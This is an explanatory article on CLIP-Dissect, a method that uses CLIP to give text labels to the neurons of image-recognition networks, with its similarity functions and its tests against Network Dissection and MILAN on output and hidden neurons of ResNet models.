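# CLIP-Dissect: automatic labels for the neurons of vision networks

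## How CLIP-Dissect names a neuron

CLIP-Dissect gives each neuron in an image-recognition network a short text label for what the neuron responds to, usually a single English word such as "stripes", "green" or "bathroom". Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng of the University of California, San Diego, introduced the method in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) and presented it in 2023 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Earlier methods depended on human labelling. Network Dissection needed images in which people had marked the content pixel by pixel, and MILAN needed captions that people had written for the images that activate a neuron. CLIP-Dissect needs neither because it uses CLIP, an existing model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image.

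### Neurons, activations and labels

A neural network for images performs many simple calculations, arranged in layers. Each layer consists of small units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for a given image. A high activation means that the neuron responds strongly to that image. In a convolutional network, a common type for image recognition, "neuron" here means a channel, which is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position of the image. A channel therefore outputs a grid of numbers, one per position, and anyone labeling the channel has to choose how to condense the grid into a single activation.

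A network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes has 1,000 output neurons, each of which stands for one class by design. Nobody assigns roles to the hidden neurons between input and output. During training, one may come to respond to stripes, another to the colour red, and another to something that no short phrase describes. People can work out these roles by looking at the images that activate each neuron most, but there are many neurons to check. ResNet-50, the convolutional network in most of the tests of CLIP-Dissect, has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden block alone. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with 12 layers of 768 neurons each.

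Oikarinen and Weng want to know what neurons do because this can expose a network's biases and likely failures before anyone relies on it. The later paper *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the goal of labeling as a human-readable approximation of the function from an image to the neuron's activation. A label therefore has to fit the images that activate the neuron and exclude those that don't. In the paper's example of a neuron that responds to pets, the label "dog" is too narrow because it misses cats, and "animal" is too broad because it includes bears and flamingos.

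Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are the right thing to label. Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, many switched to studying units that a second model extracts from the network. More recently, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes this problem in InceptionV1, an early image model, mostly to flaws in its architecture, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neither work settles the question for image networks in general, because Shone and Dunlap studied language models and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If they are right,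 though, a list of neuron labels is more useful than it seemed when CLIP-Dissect appeared.

### How CLIP scores a text against an image

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images that they collected from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a word or phrase into a vector of the same length. Because both vectors lie in the same space, one can measure how close an image is to a text.

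Training makes that closeness meaningful. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and compares every image with every text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals the inner product when both vectors have length 1. The step then adjusts the encoders so that the cosine rises for matching pairs and falls for all the others. After enough steps, a photograph of a zebra lies closer to the word "zebra" than to "bathroom".

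CLIP can classify images into categories it was not trained on. One encodes the category names and the image, then picks the name whose encoding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. In this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect needs only CLIP's ability to score how well any phrase matches any image.

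### From three inputs to a label

The user supplies the network to be examined, a set of N probing images and a set of M concepts. The method records the neurons' activations on the probing images, which need no labels, so any image collection will do. The concept set is the list of words or phrases from which the neurons' labels come. In Oikarinen and Weng's code repository *CLIP-Dissect* (2023), it is a plain text file with one concept per line, and users can replace it with another.

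By default, the concept set is the 20,000 most common English words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly use the ImageNet validation set combined with Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, as probing images. They use Broden's images without its pixel labels. Dorszewski and colleagues, who kept these settings, report 50,000 images from ImageNet and 63,305 from Broden, for a total of 113,305.

The first step does not involve the network under examination. CLIP encodes all the images and all the concepts, and the method stores the inner product of every image vector I with every concept vector T in a matrix P of N rows and M columns:

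P(i, j) = I(i) · T(j)

The code first scales all the vectors to length 1, so each entry of P is a cosine. With the default word list and the 113,305 images, P has about 2.3 billion entries. P does not depend on the network being examined, so the user can reuse it for any number of networks.

In the second step, the same images go through the network, and the method records how strongly each neuron responds. For a convolutional neuron, it averages the grid of numbers over all positions to get one activation per image. Averaging discards where in the picture the neuron responded, which matters later for simple patterns. The code can also take the maximum instead. For a vision transformer, the method reads the value at a single fixed position, and a fully connected layer has no grid to condense. Each neuron k now has a vector q of N activations.

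The third step compares q with every column of P and picks the concept whose column is most similar. They can be compared because both contain one number per image, for the same images in the same order. The "zebra" column holds CLIP's score for "zebra" on each image, and q holds the neuron's activation on each image. If both are highest for the same images, "zebra" is a reasonable name for the neuron.

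The images are the only link between CLIP and the network, so the method works for different architectures and requires no training. It returns a best match for every neuron, even those with no clear role, so a label alone is not evidence that the neuron has a simple meaning.

### Four ways to measure similarity

Everything in the third step hangs on what "most similar" means. Oikarinen and Weng tried four similarity functions.

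Cosine similarity, the obvious candidate, performs badly. It multiplies the neuron's activation on each image by CLIP's score for the concept, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. Of the cosine labels Oikarinen and Weng display for eight neurons, they judged only one adequate. They think this is probably because cosine gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. This is plausible because the sum covers all 113,305 images, and the 100 that activate the neuron most are less than 0.1% of them. Slight variations across thousands of irrelevant images can outweigh a clear match on the few that matter.

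Later work supports that diagnosis. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) needed a similarity function with usable gradients so that they could train neurons towards chosen concepts. They normalised both vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubed every entry and then took the cosine. Cubing gives the largest entries much more weight than the rest. This "cos cubed" function named 63.33% of ResNet-50's output neurons correctly on average, compared with 10.38% for plain cosine. Because it changes both the centring and the weighting, we can't tell from this result how much each contributed to the gain.

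Rank reorder uses the order of CLIP's scores rather than their size. It takes the 5% of images that activate the neuron most and rearranges the neuron's activations into the order in which CLIP ranks those images for the concept. The similarity is the negative of the distance between the rearranged list and the original. If CLIP and the neuron rank the images identically, the distance is zero. The code adds two corrections that the paper's formula leaves out. It divides the distance by the distance a random shuffle would give, and then by the square root of the concept's average score on those images. The second correction favours concepts that not only order the images as the neuron does but also fit them well.

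WPMI, short for weighted pointwise mutual information, comes from research on image captioning. It starts from a set B of the images that activate the neuron most, 28 of them in Oikarinen and Weng's experiments, and scores a concept t by

log p(t|B) − λ log p(t)

Here p(t|B) is the probability that the concept describes all the images in B, and p(t) is the probability that it would describe the example set of an arbitrary neuron. The weight λ sets how heavily the score penalizes common concepts. With λ = 1, the score is the logarithm of p(t|B)/p(t), the ratio of how well the concept fits this neuron's images to how well it fits example sets in general.

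WPMI uses the same cutoff of 28 images for every neuron, even though one neuron may have hundreds of probing images that show its concept and another only five. SoftWPMI, the function that Oikarinen and Weng settled on, replaces this fixed cutoff with a gradual one.

### SoftWPMI step by step

CLIP's scores are cosines, and SoftWPMI needs probabilities. A softmax makes the conversion. For each image x it multiplies the scores of all concepts by a constant a, raises e to each result, and divides by the sum over all concepts:

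p(t|x) = exp(a · P(x, t)) / sum over all concepts s of exp(a · P(x, s))

The probabilities for one image now add up to 1 across the concept set. Oikarinen and Weng call *a* the temperature and set it to 10. At that setting, if one concept's cosine is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability is e (about 2.7) times as high. With 20,000 words in the set, even a word that fits the image well has only a small probability.

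Next comes the uncertainty about the example set. Suppose that there is a true set B of images that represent the neuron's concept, but that one knows only the probability p(x in B) with which each image x belongs to it. If x belongs, it contributes the factor p(t|x) to the product that makes up p(t|B). If it does not belong, it contributes a factor of 1, which changes nothing. The expected factor is the average of the two cases:

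p(x in B) · p(t|x) + (1 − p(x in B)) · 1 = 1 + p(x in B)(p(t|x) − 1)

On the assumption that the images' memberships are independent of one another, the expected value of the whole product is the product of these expected factors. Its logarithm is a sum, and that sum is the first term of the score:

sum over all images x of log(1 + p(x in B)(p(t|x) − 1))

When every membership is exactly 0 or 1, this reduces to ordinary WPMI.

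The second term needs p(t), the probability that a concept describes an arbitrary set of images, which is unknown. Oikarinen and Weng estimate it by computing the same product for every neuron in the layer, each with its own example set, and taking the average. SoftWPMI subtracts λ times the logarithm of that average, with λ = 1. A word that fits the images of nearly every neuron has a high average and loses most of its score, while a word that fits few neurons keeps it. A neuron's label therefore depends partly on the other neurons in its layer, so the same neuron could get a different label in a different layer.

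Oikarinen and Weng set each image's membership by its rank alone. It is 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, falls in a straight line to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. Using only 100 images per neuron limits the computation. The formula magnifies the small differences in membership. An image with membership 0.998 can never contribute a factor below 0.002, and one with membership 0.97 can never contribute one below 0.03. When the probabilities are tiny, as they are with 20,000 words, a small change in p(t|x) therefore moves the logarithm about fifteen times as far for the top image as for the hundredth. These minimum values also limit how much a single image on which the concept scores close to zero can lower a good label's score in SoftWPMI. In ordinary WPMI, one such image can be enough to rule the label out.

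An invented example shows how the two terms work together. Three images have memberships of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the candidate labels are "zebra" and "animal". "Zebra" has a probability of 0.4 on the first image and 0.5 on the second, while "animal" has 0.5 and 0.4. The third image has no effect because its membership is 0. Averaged over all neurons in the layer, the products are 0.03 for "zebra" and 0.14 for "animal".

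| | "zebra" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Factor from image 1 (membership 1) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Factor from image 2 (membership 0.5) | 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.75 | 1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.70 |
| Factor from image 3 (membership 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average product over the layer | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Product divided by average | 10 | 2.5 |
| Score (natural logarithm, λ = 1) | 2.30 | 0.92 |

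"Animal" leads on the products alone, but it also suits many other neurons in the layer. Adjusting the score for this puts "zebra" clearly ahead. In this example, any λ above about 0.1 reverses the order.

### How the four functions compare

Oikarinen and Weng compared the functions on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the right label for each neuron is the name of its class. They used the 1,000 class names as the concept set and counted only exact matches as correct, so a random guess would be right once in a thousand times. They ran the test with four sets of probing images. One was the CIFAR-100 training set, which has small pictures in 100 everyday classes and lacks many of ImageNet's categories, including every dog breed. The table gives the share of correct labels, with the later cos cubed function added.

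| Function | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet validation | ImageNet validation and Broden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 10.38% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 68.38% |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 61.20% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 76.78% |
| Cos cubed | 31.0% | 49.4% | 87.4% | 85.5% | 63.33% |

SoftWPMI scores highest in every column. Its lead over WPMI is 8 percentage points on the ImageNet validation images and more than 22 on CIFAR-100 and on Broden. One would expect this pattern if gradual membership helps most when the probing images contain few true examples of a class and images of other things fill the top of the ranking. But the comparison does not isolate that cause, because the two methods also ran with different settings. WPMI used 28 images, a temperature of 2 and λ = 0.6, while SoftWPMI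 used 100 images, a temperature of 10 and λ = 1. Any of these differences may have contributed to the lead.

With the 20,000 common words as the concept set, SoftWPMI has almost no lead over WPMI. Many class names are not on that list, so Oikarinen and Weng scored each label by how close it was in meaning to the class name, using the cosine similarity of the two embeddings in a separate language model. SoftWPMI averaged 0.453, WPMI 0.448, rank reorder 0.426 and plain cosine 0.258. On the ImageNet validation images, WPMI was slightly ahead, at 0.530 to SoftWPMI's 0.526.

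Oikarinen and Weng chose WPMI's values because they gave the best results on the output neurons of ResNet-50, the same neurons used in this comparison. They also chose SoftWPMI's rank-based memberships because those performed best. This tuning could explain a gap of a few points between two of the better functions, but it could hardly explain why plain cosine scores 50 points below the weakest of the other three.

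## Tests on neurons whose role is known, against Network Dissection and MILAN

Checking a neuron's label requires knowing the correct one, which isn't available for hidden neurons. Oikarinen and Weng therefore made their main numerical comparison on output neurons, each of which represents one named class. They compared CLIP-Dissect mainly with Network Dissection and MILAN, which differ from it in what they need and in which labels they can give. Both differences affect the scores.

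### How Network Dissection works

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first automatic method for labelling single neurons. It treats each neuron as a tool for outlining one kind of thing in pictures, and labels the neuron with the thing it outlines best.

Network Dissection requires images in which the concepts are already outlined. Bau and colleagues merged five image collections into Broden, whose labels cover objects, object parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. Network Dissection compares each neuron with 1,197 concepts.

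The network first processes every Broden image, and the method finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges each grid of activations to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above that level. Finally, it compares the marked area with the labelled area of each concept by intersection over union (IoU), summed over the dataset:

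IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

The score is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they never overlap, so a label that is too broad or too narrow scores below 1. For the pet neuron described earlier, Oikarinen and colleagues compute the score by counting whole images instead of pixels. On their six images, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

Bau and colleagues accept a match if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and use the best match as the label. A good match can still have a low IoU because the marked area is only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept fills 10% of the pixels, its IoU can't rise much above 0.05, even when every marked pixel lies on the concept.

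Bau and colleagues also asked crowdworkers whether the labels described the image regions that most activated each neuron. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places, and counted only neurons for which raters had agreed with an existing human label. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which they attribute to Broden having few simple colours and textures. They also warn that a neuron will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden. Adding a concept requires finding and labelling new images.

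### How MILAN works

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN to produce labels that no fixed list contains, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions highlighted, and generates a short description of them.

MILAN's training data came from crowdworkers, who were shown such image sets and asked what the highlighted regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, giving 60,000 descriptions. A captioning model trained on these descriptions estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe the image set E with the words d. A separate language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron. MILAN generates candidate descriptions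 and picks the one with the highest WPMI, with λ set to 0.2. CLIP-Dissect can also use WPMI, but it gets the two probabilities from CLIP's scores.

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on four networks whose neurons they had left out of its training. They measured agreement with the human descriptions using BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25. On unfamiliar content, MILAN mislabeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it sometimes gave vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues present the experiments as a sanity check on the trained models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

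### What each method needs and which labels it can give

| | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelling | Labelled pixels for every concept | 60,000 descriptions, for training only | None |
| Probing images | Broden | Any | Any |
| Other models it relies on | None | A captioning model and a language model, both trained for the task | CLIP |
| Possible labels | Broden's concepts | Free text | Any entry in the user's concept set |
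| Uses the position of the response in the image | Yes | Yes | No |

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) classes CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary as open, like MILAN's. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) counts the need for a list of possible labels as a limitation, because a single word often can't capture what a neuron in a middle layer does. Both descriptions are fair, since users can put any phrase on the list but the method can't return a phrase that isn't on it.

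A long list of candidate labels also includes words that hardly describe pictures. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares labels for ResNet-50 neurons and finds that CLIP-Dissect gives more abstract ones than Network Dissection, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". CLIP-Dissect's labels are also more varied and include some good matches that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for one neuron.

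### Output neurons of ResNet-50

Oikarinen and Weng score these labels as they did when comparing similarity functions, by exact match if the class name is on the list and otherwise by closeness in meaning. Both scores compare text with text, so they avoid testing a label on the same images that produced it, a problem Oikarinen and colleagues later warned about.

Oikarinen and Weng used two text encoders to measure how close each label was to the correct one. One belongs to a CLIP model, so it might favour labels that CLIP helped to choose. The other, mpnet, is a separate language model and therefore the safer measure. CLIP-Dissect scores highest with both encoders, while MILAN scores above Network Dissection with the CLIP encoder and below it with mpnet.

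Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, a paper on their rival method. The table gives the average mpnet similarity over the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50 in both tests.

| Method | Probing images | Possible labels | Original test | Rerun of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden's concepts | 0.295 | 0.326 |
| MILAN | ImageNet validation | Free text | 0.279 | 0.309 |
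| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.395 | – |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | Broden's concepts | – | 0.454 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 3,000 common words | – | 0.446 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 20,000 common words | 0.526 | – |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | The 1,000 class names | 0.975 | – |

CLIP-Dissect leads in both tests, including the one run by competitors, but the size of its lead is harder to interpret. In the original test, CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 words scores 0.526, which is 0.231 ahead of Network Dissection. When it uses Broden's images, as Network Dissection does, its score drops to 0.395, and more than half of the lead disappears. The ImageNet validation set gives CLIP-Dissect plenty of examples, with 50 photographs of every class in the test. Being able to use them is arguably a strength of the method, since Network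 Dissection can't use photographs whose pixels nobody has labelled.

The concept set has an even larger effect. Replacing the 20,000 common words with the class names raises the score from 0.526 to 0.975, although the neurons, the images and the matching procedure stay the same. That gain is almost twice the gap between CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection. Bai and colleagues in Weng's lab later tested a new method that writes free text. On output neurons, they compared it only with MILAN. They left out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because a concept set can contain the correct class name or something close to it, which would be an unfair advantage over methods that have to find the words themselves. For a hidden neuron, nobody knows beforehand whether the concept set contains the right word.

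Oikarinen and Weng tuned their method on these same output neurons, which may also have helped it. Ji and colleagues' rerun uses the same network, so it doesn't remove this possible advantage.

Network Dissection may also be at a disadvantage in tests of this kind. Bau and colleagues designed it for convolutional layers, where each neuron produces a grid of values that can be laid over the image. An output neuron produces one number for the whole image, so being able to locate where in the image a neuron responds is of little help in the test.

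### Output neurons of ResNet-18

In a second comparison, Oikarinen and Weng gave CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection the same vocabulary, the concepts in Broden. They used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories such as kitchens and coasts. Broden includes 267 of the category names, so they scored exact matches on the output neurons for those 267 categories. They left out MILAN because its free-text descriptions rarely reproduce the exact wording of a class name.

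CLIP-Dissect named 58.05% of the neurons correctly and Network Dissection 43.82%, or 155 neurons against 117. This is stronger evidence than the ResNet-50 scores. Network Dissection had the right answers on its list, along with human labels for the images, while CLIP-Dissect used no labels. The margin depends on the similarity function. In the first version of their paper, Oikarinen and Weng used rank reorder instead of SoftWPMI, and CLIP-Dissect named 48.69% correctly, or 130 neurons, which would have reduced its lead from 38 neurons to 13.

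### Run times

Oikarinen and Weng also timed the methods on five layers of ResNet-50, from the first convolution to the last hidden block, using one Tesla P100 graphics card. These layers contain 3,904 neurons.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s |
| Network Dissection | More than 4 hours |

CLIP-Dissect was about 14 times as fast as MILAN and more than 60 times as fast as Network Dissection. Much of the difference from Network Dissection arises because Network Dissection compares areas pixel by pixel for every pair of neuron and concept, whereas CLIP-Dissect uses one number per image and, under SoftWPMI, only 100 images per neuron. The times cover only the labelling of neurons, not the training of CLIP or the human work of producing Broden and MILAN's training data.

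### Naming things that no probing image shows

With CIFAR-100 as the probing images, CLIP-Dissect correctly labeled some neurons for things that the images do not contain. The CIFAR-100 training set has no pictures of dogs or birds. Oikarinen and Weng found that CLIP-Dissect, using the 1,000 class names as possible labels, assigned the correct breed to 46 of ResNet-50's 118 dog-breed neurons and the correct species to 22 of its 59 bird neurons. The images that most activated the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron included dolphins and dinosaurs.

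Network Dissection cannot label a neuron "heron" if no image contains a heron. No pixel then carries that label, so the intersection is empty and the IoU is 0 for every neuron. MILAN is very unlikely to produce the label either, because it imitates the descriptions people write, and people don't write "heron" when they see dolphins.

CLIP-Dissect can succeed without pictures of a neuron's concept because it needs only pictures that resemble that concept. A heron neuron responds more to some pictures than to others even when none shows a heron, perhaps because of a colour or the curve of a neck. If CLIP also scores "little blue heron" slightly higher on those pictures than on the rest, the two patterns match. A small difference can be enough because SoftWPMI corrects for how well the phrase suits other neurons. Oikarinen and Weng did not test this explanation, but it agrees with the results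 for all 1,000 classes in their code repository. With CIFAR-100, the right name came first for fewer than half of the neurons but was among the top five for 79.4%.

The same ability makes labels harder to check. In this test, 72 dog neurons and 37 bird neurons got the wrong name, which is more than 60% of each group. Oikarinen and Weng could identify the errors because they had the class names. A user who sees a hidden neuron labelled "heron" above a row of dolphin images can't tell whether the label is wrong or reflects something subtle.

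### From output neurons to the last hidden layer

Training does not tie hidden neurons to named classes, so a method can label output neurons well and still mislabel hidden ones. Kopf and colleagues object that the test covers only output neurons and fixed labels. Ji and colleagues say that it cannot assess labels in the layer before the output. Their method scores 0.455 on the test, almost the same as CLIP-Dissect, but they report a large lead on hidden neurons using a different measure.

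Oikarinen and Weng tried to narrow this gap with two experiments on the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, which feeds directly into the output neurons. A reviewer suggested the first, which tests whether a hidden neuron's label reveals what is in the picture. For each image, they took the class that the network predicted and found the hidden neuron that contributed most to it. The contribution is the neuron's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to that class:

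contribution of neuron j to class c = W(c, j) · activation of j

Using only this neuron's label, they then found the class name closest to it in meaning and checked whether this was the image's class. Labels from CLIP-Dissect led to the right class for 10.28% of the images, compared with 3.36% for Network Dissection and 2.31% for MILAN. A random choice among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

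The neuron that contributes most to "zebra" may respond to stripes, and "stripes" would then be a correct label that leads to the wrong class. The low figures therefore don't mean that 90% of the labels are wrong, and Oikarinen and Weng use them to compare methods, not to measure accuracy. The comparison favours CLIP-Dissect by a factor of three on hidden neurons. But it also favours labels that resemble ImageNet's class names, and a list of 20,000 words contains more of those than Broden's set of concepts does.

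The other experiment began as a study of the network itself. Each output neuron is connected to all 2,048 hidden neurons, which gives about 2 million connections in total. When a connection has a large positive weight, the output neuron tends to respond when the hidden neuron does, so the two should represent similar things. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the hidden neurons with CLIP-Dissect and used the class names as labels for the output neurons. They then used mpnet to measure how similar the two labels were for each connection.

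Neurons connected by larger weights had more similar labels, with a correlation of r = 0.120 over all the weights and r = 0.258 over the 50,000 largest. Oikarinen and Weng conclude from the strongest connections that some single hidden neurons already represent a class almost completely. The correlation also supports the labels indirectly, because CLIP-Dissect does not use the weights, and labels unrelated to the neurons' roles should produce a correlation near zero.

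But the link is weak for individual connections. A correlation of 0.120 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in similarity, and one of 0.258 for about 7%. The connections are also not independent, because each hidden neuron's label appears in 1,000 of the 2 million pairs, so the reported p-values, below 10⁻³⁰⁰, overstate the certainty if they were calculated assuming independence.

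## Tests on hidden neurons: human ratings, generated images and resampling

People can judge whether a hidden neuron's label fits by looking at the images that activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng began with this kind of test.

### Ratings of the top-activating images

Oikarinen and Weng randomly chose 500 neurons, 50 from each of five layers in both the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Two evaluators looked at the ten probing images that activated each neuron most and decided whether CLIP-Dissect's label matched them. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0. "Maybe" meant that about half of the images fit, or that the label was slightly off or too generic.

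The average score was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng read this as the share of neurons that the labels describe well, although answering "maybe" for every neuron would produce a score of 0.5. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons and opposite answers for 2.4%. The rest of their disagreements involved a "maybe".

After the conference, Oikarinen and Weng ran a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three workers rated each label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, for up to 200 neurons per layer. The average was 3.57, between neutral and agree. Oikarinen and Weng also labeled some neurons with random words from the concept set, and these labels averaged 2.61. CLIP-Dissect's labels were clearly better, but by less than one point. Oikarinen and Weng had expected random words to score lower and take the result as a sign of noise in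 the ratings.

| Layer | Evaluators, ResNet-18 (0 to 1) | Evaluators, ResNet-50 (0 to 1) | Workers, ResNet-18 (1 to 5) | Workers, ResNet-50 (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Block 1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| Block 2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Block 3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Block 4 (last hidden) | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

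The first convolution does best in all four columns, and the last hidden block comes second. Many neurons in the first layer respond to colours and simple patterns, for which English has short words. But raters can easily accept a wrong label there. In ResNet-152, a larger network, CLIP-Dissect labelled one first-layer neuron "underwater" and another "zebra", when the neurons probably respond to blue and to stripes. If all the top-activating images show the sea, a rater has no reason to reject "underwater", and human annotators made the same mistake. Oikarinen and Weng think CLIP-Dissect has trouble with simple patterns partly because it ignores where in the image a neuron responds.

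Oikarinen and Weng also used the evaluators' scores to set a cutoff for calling a neuron interpretable. They chose 0.16, the lowest SoftWPMI score above which neurons averaged at least 0.75 with the evaluators. By this standard, 69.7% of the neurons in ResNet-18 and 77.8% of those in ResNet-50 are interpretable. Neurons at or below the cutoff still averaged 0.53, so it only separates better labels from worse ones. A low score also doesn't show whether the neuron has no simple role or the concept set lacks the right word.

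### What ratings of top images miss

Ten images are a tiny sample of what a neuron responds to. For some of the neurons with the clearest roles, Oikarinen and Weng also sampled from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of probing images. The labels mostly fit the top 0.1%, which is about 113 images in their usual set. Images from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only loosely related to the label. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because the probing set may contain only a few images of a given object. Labels for colours, which appear in many images, fit the wider samples better.

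In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues made the objection precise. They showed that rating the top-activating images measures only recall:

recall = top-activating images that fit the label / all top-activating images

This measure doesn't penalize a label for also fitting thousands of images that don't activate the neuron. Precision does, because it is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. An example of the difference is the pet neuron, whose six images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

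| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU identifies "pet" as the right label, because "animal" has the same recall and "dog" has the same precision. Oikarinen and Weng's evaluators could partly guard against overly generic labels by answering "maybe", but they saw only images that activate the neuron, so they couldn't know whether it also responds to bears.

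Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for any measure of label quality. Both start from a correct label and a record of which images show its concept. The missing-labels test erases a random half of those marks to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds marks to random images until the number of marks doubles, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on real neurons and other units from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a measure's score had to drop for more than 90% of the neurons in every version.

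Five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed because it dropped for 98.7% of the real neurons in the missing-labels test but for none in the extra-labels test. Most of the other failures arise because concepts are rare. If only a few images in a thousand show a concept, doubling the number of images labelled with it hardly changes a measure such as accuracy, which depends mainly on the many images without the concept.

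Cosine similarity passes, even though it was by far the worst way for CLIP-Dissect to choose labels. In these tests it compares the activations with marks that are zero for every irrelevant image, whereas CLIP gives irrelevant images a score too.

The result for WPMI was inconclusive. It passed the missing-labels test, but in the extra-labels test its score dropped for only 58.8% of real neurons, despite a perfect result on simulated ones. Whether it passes depends on its settings. Oikarinen and colleagues tested plain WPMI rather than SoftWPMI, so the result gives reason to suspect that some of CLIP-Dissect's labels are too broad, but doesn't show how many.

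### Correlation over a whole image set

Weng's lab then had people judge labels by one of the measures that had passed. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compared five labelling methods by their correlation score:

ρ = average over all images of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

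Here a is the neuron's activation on an image, and c is 1 if the image shows the labelled concept and 0 if not. A label scores well only if the neuron activates strongly on images that fit the label and weakly or not at all on the rest.

The study used the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, and collecting three ratings for each would be too expensive, at about $600 per label. A small random sample would be cheaper but might contain no images of a rare concept. The lab therefore used importance sampling, showing raters mostly images that activate the neuron strongly and that SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, scores as likely to show the concept. To correct for the uneven selection, it gave less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen. This gave the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images. The lab also estimated that raters were wrong about 13% of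 the time, and used Bayes' rule to combine their answers with SigLIP's estimate.

In the first version of the study, two people rated 90 images per label, which cost 72 cents per label and $720 in total. The version published in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, as *Beyond Top Activations* used three raters and 180 images per label, which comes to about $2.16 per label. The expected error of a correlation score is still around 20%.

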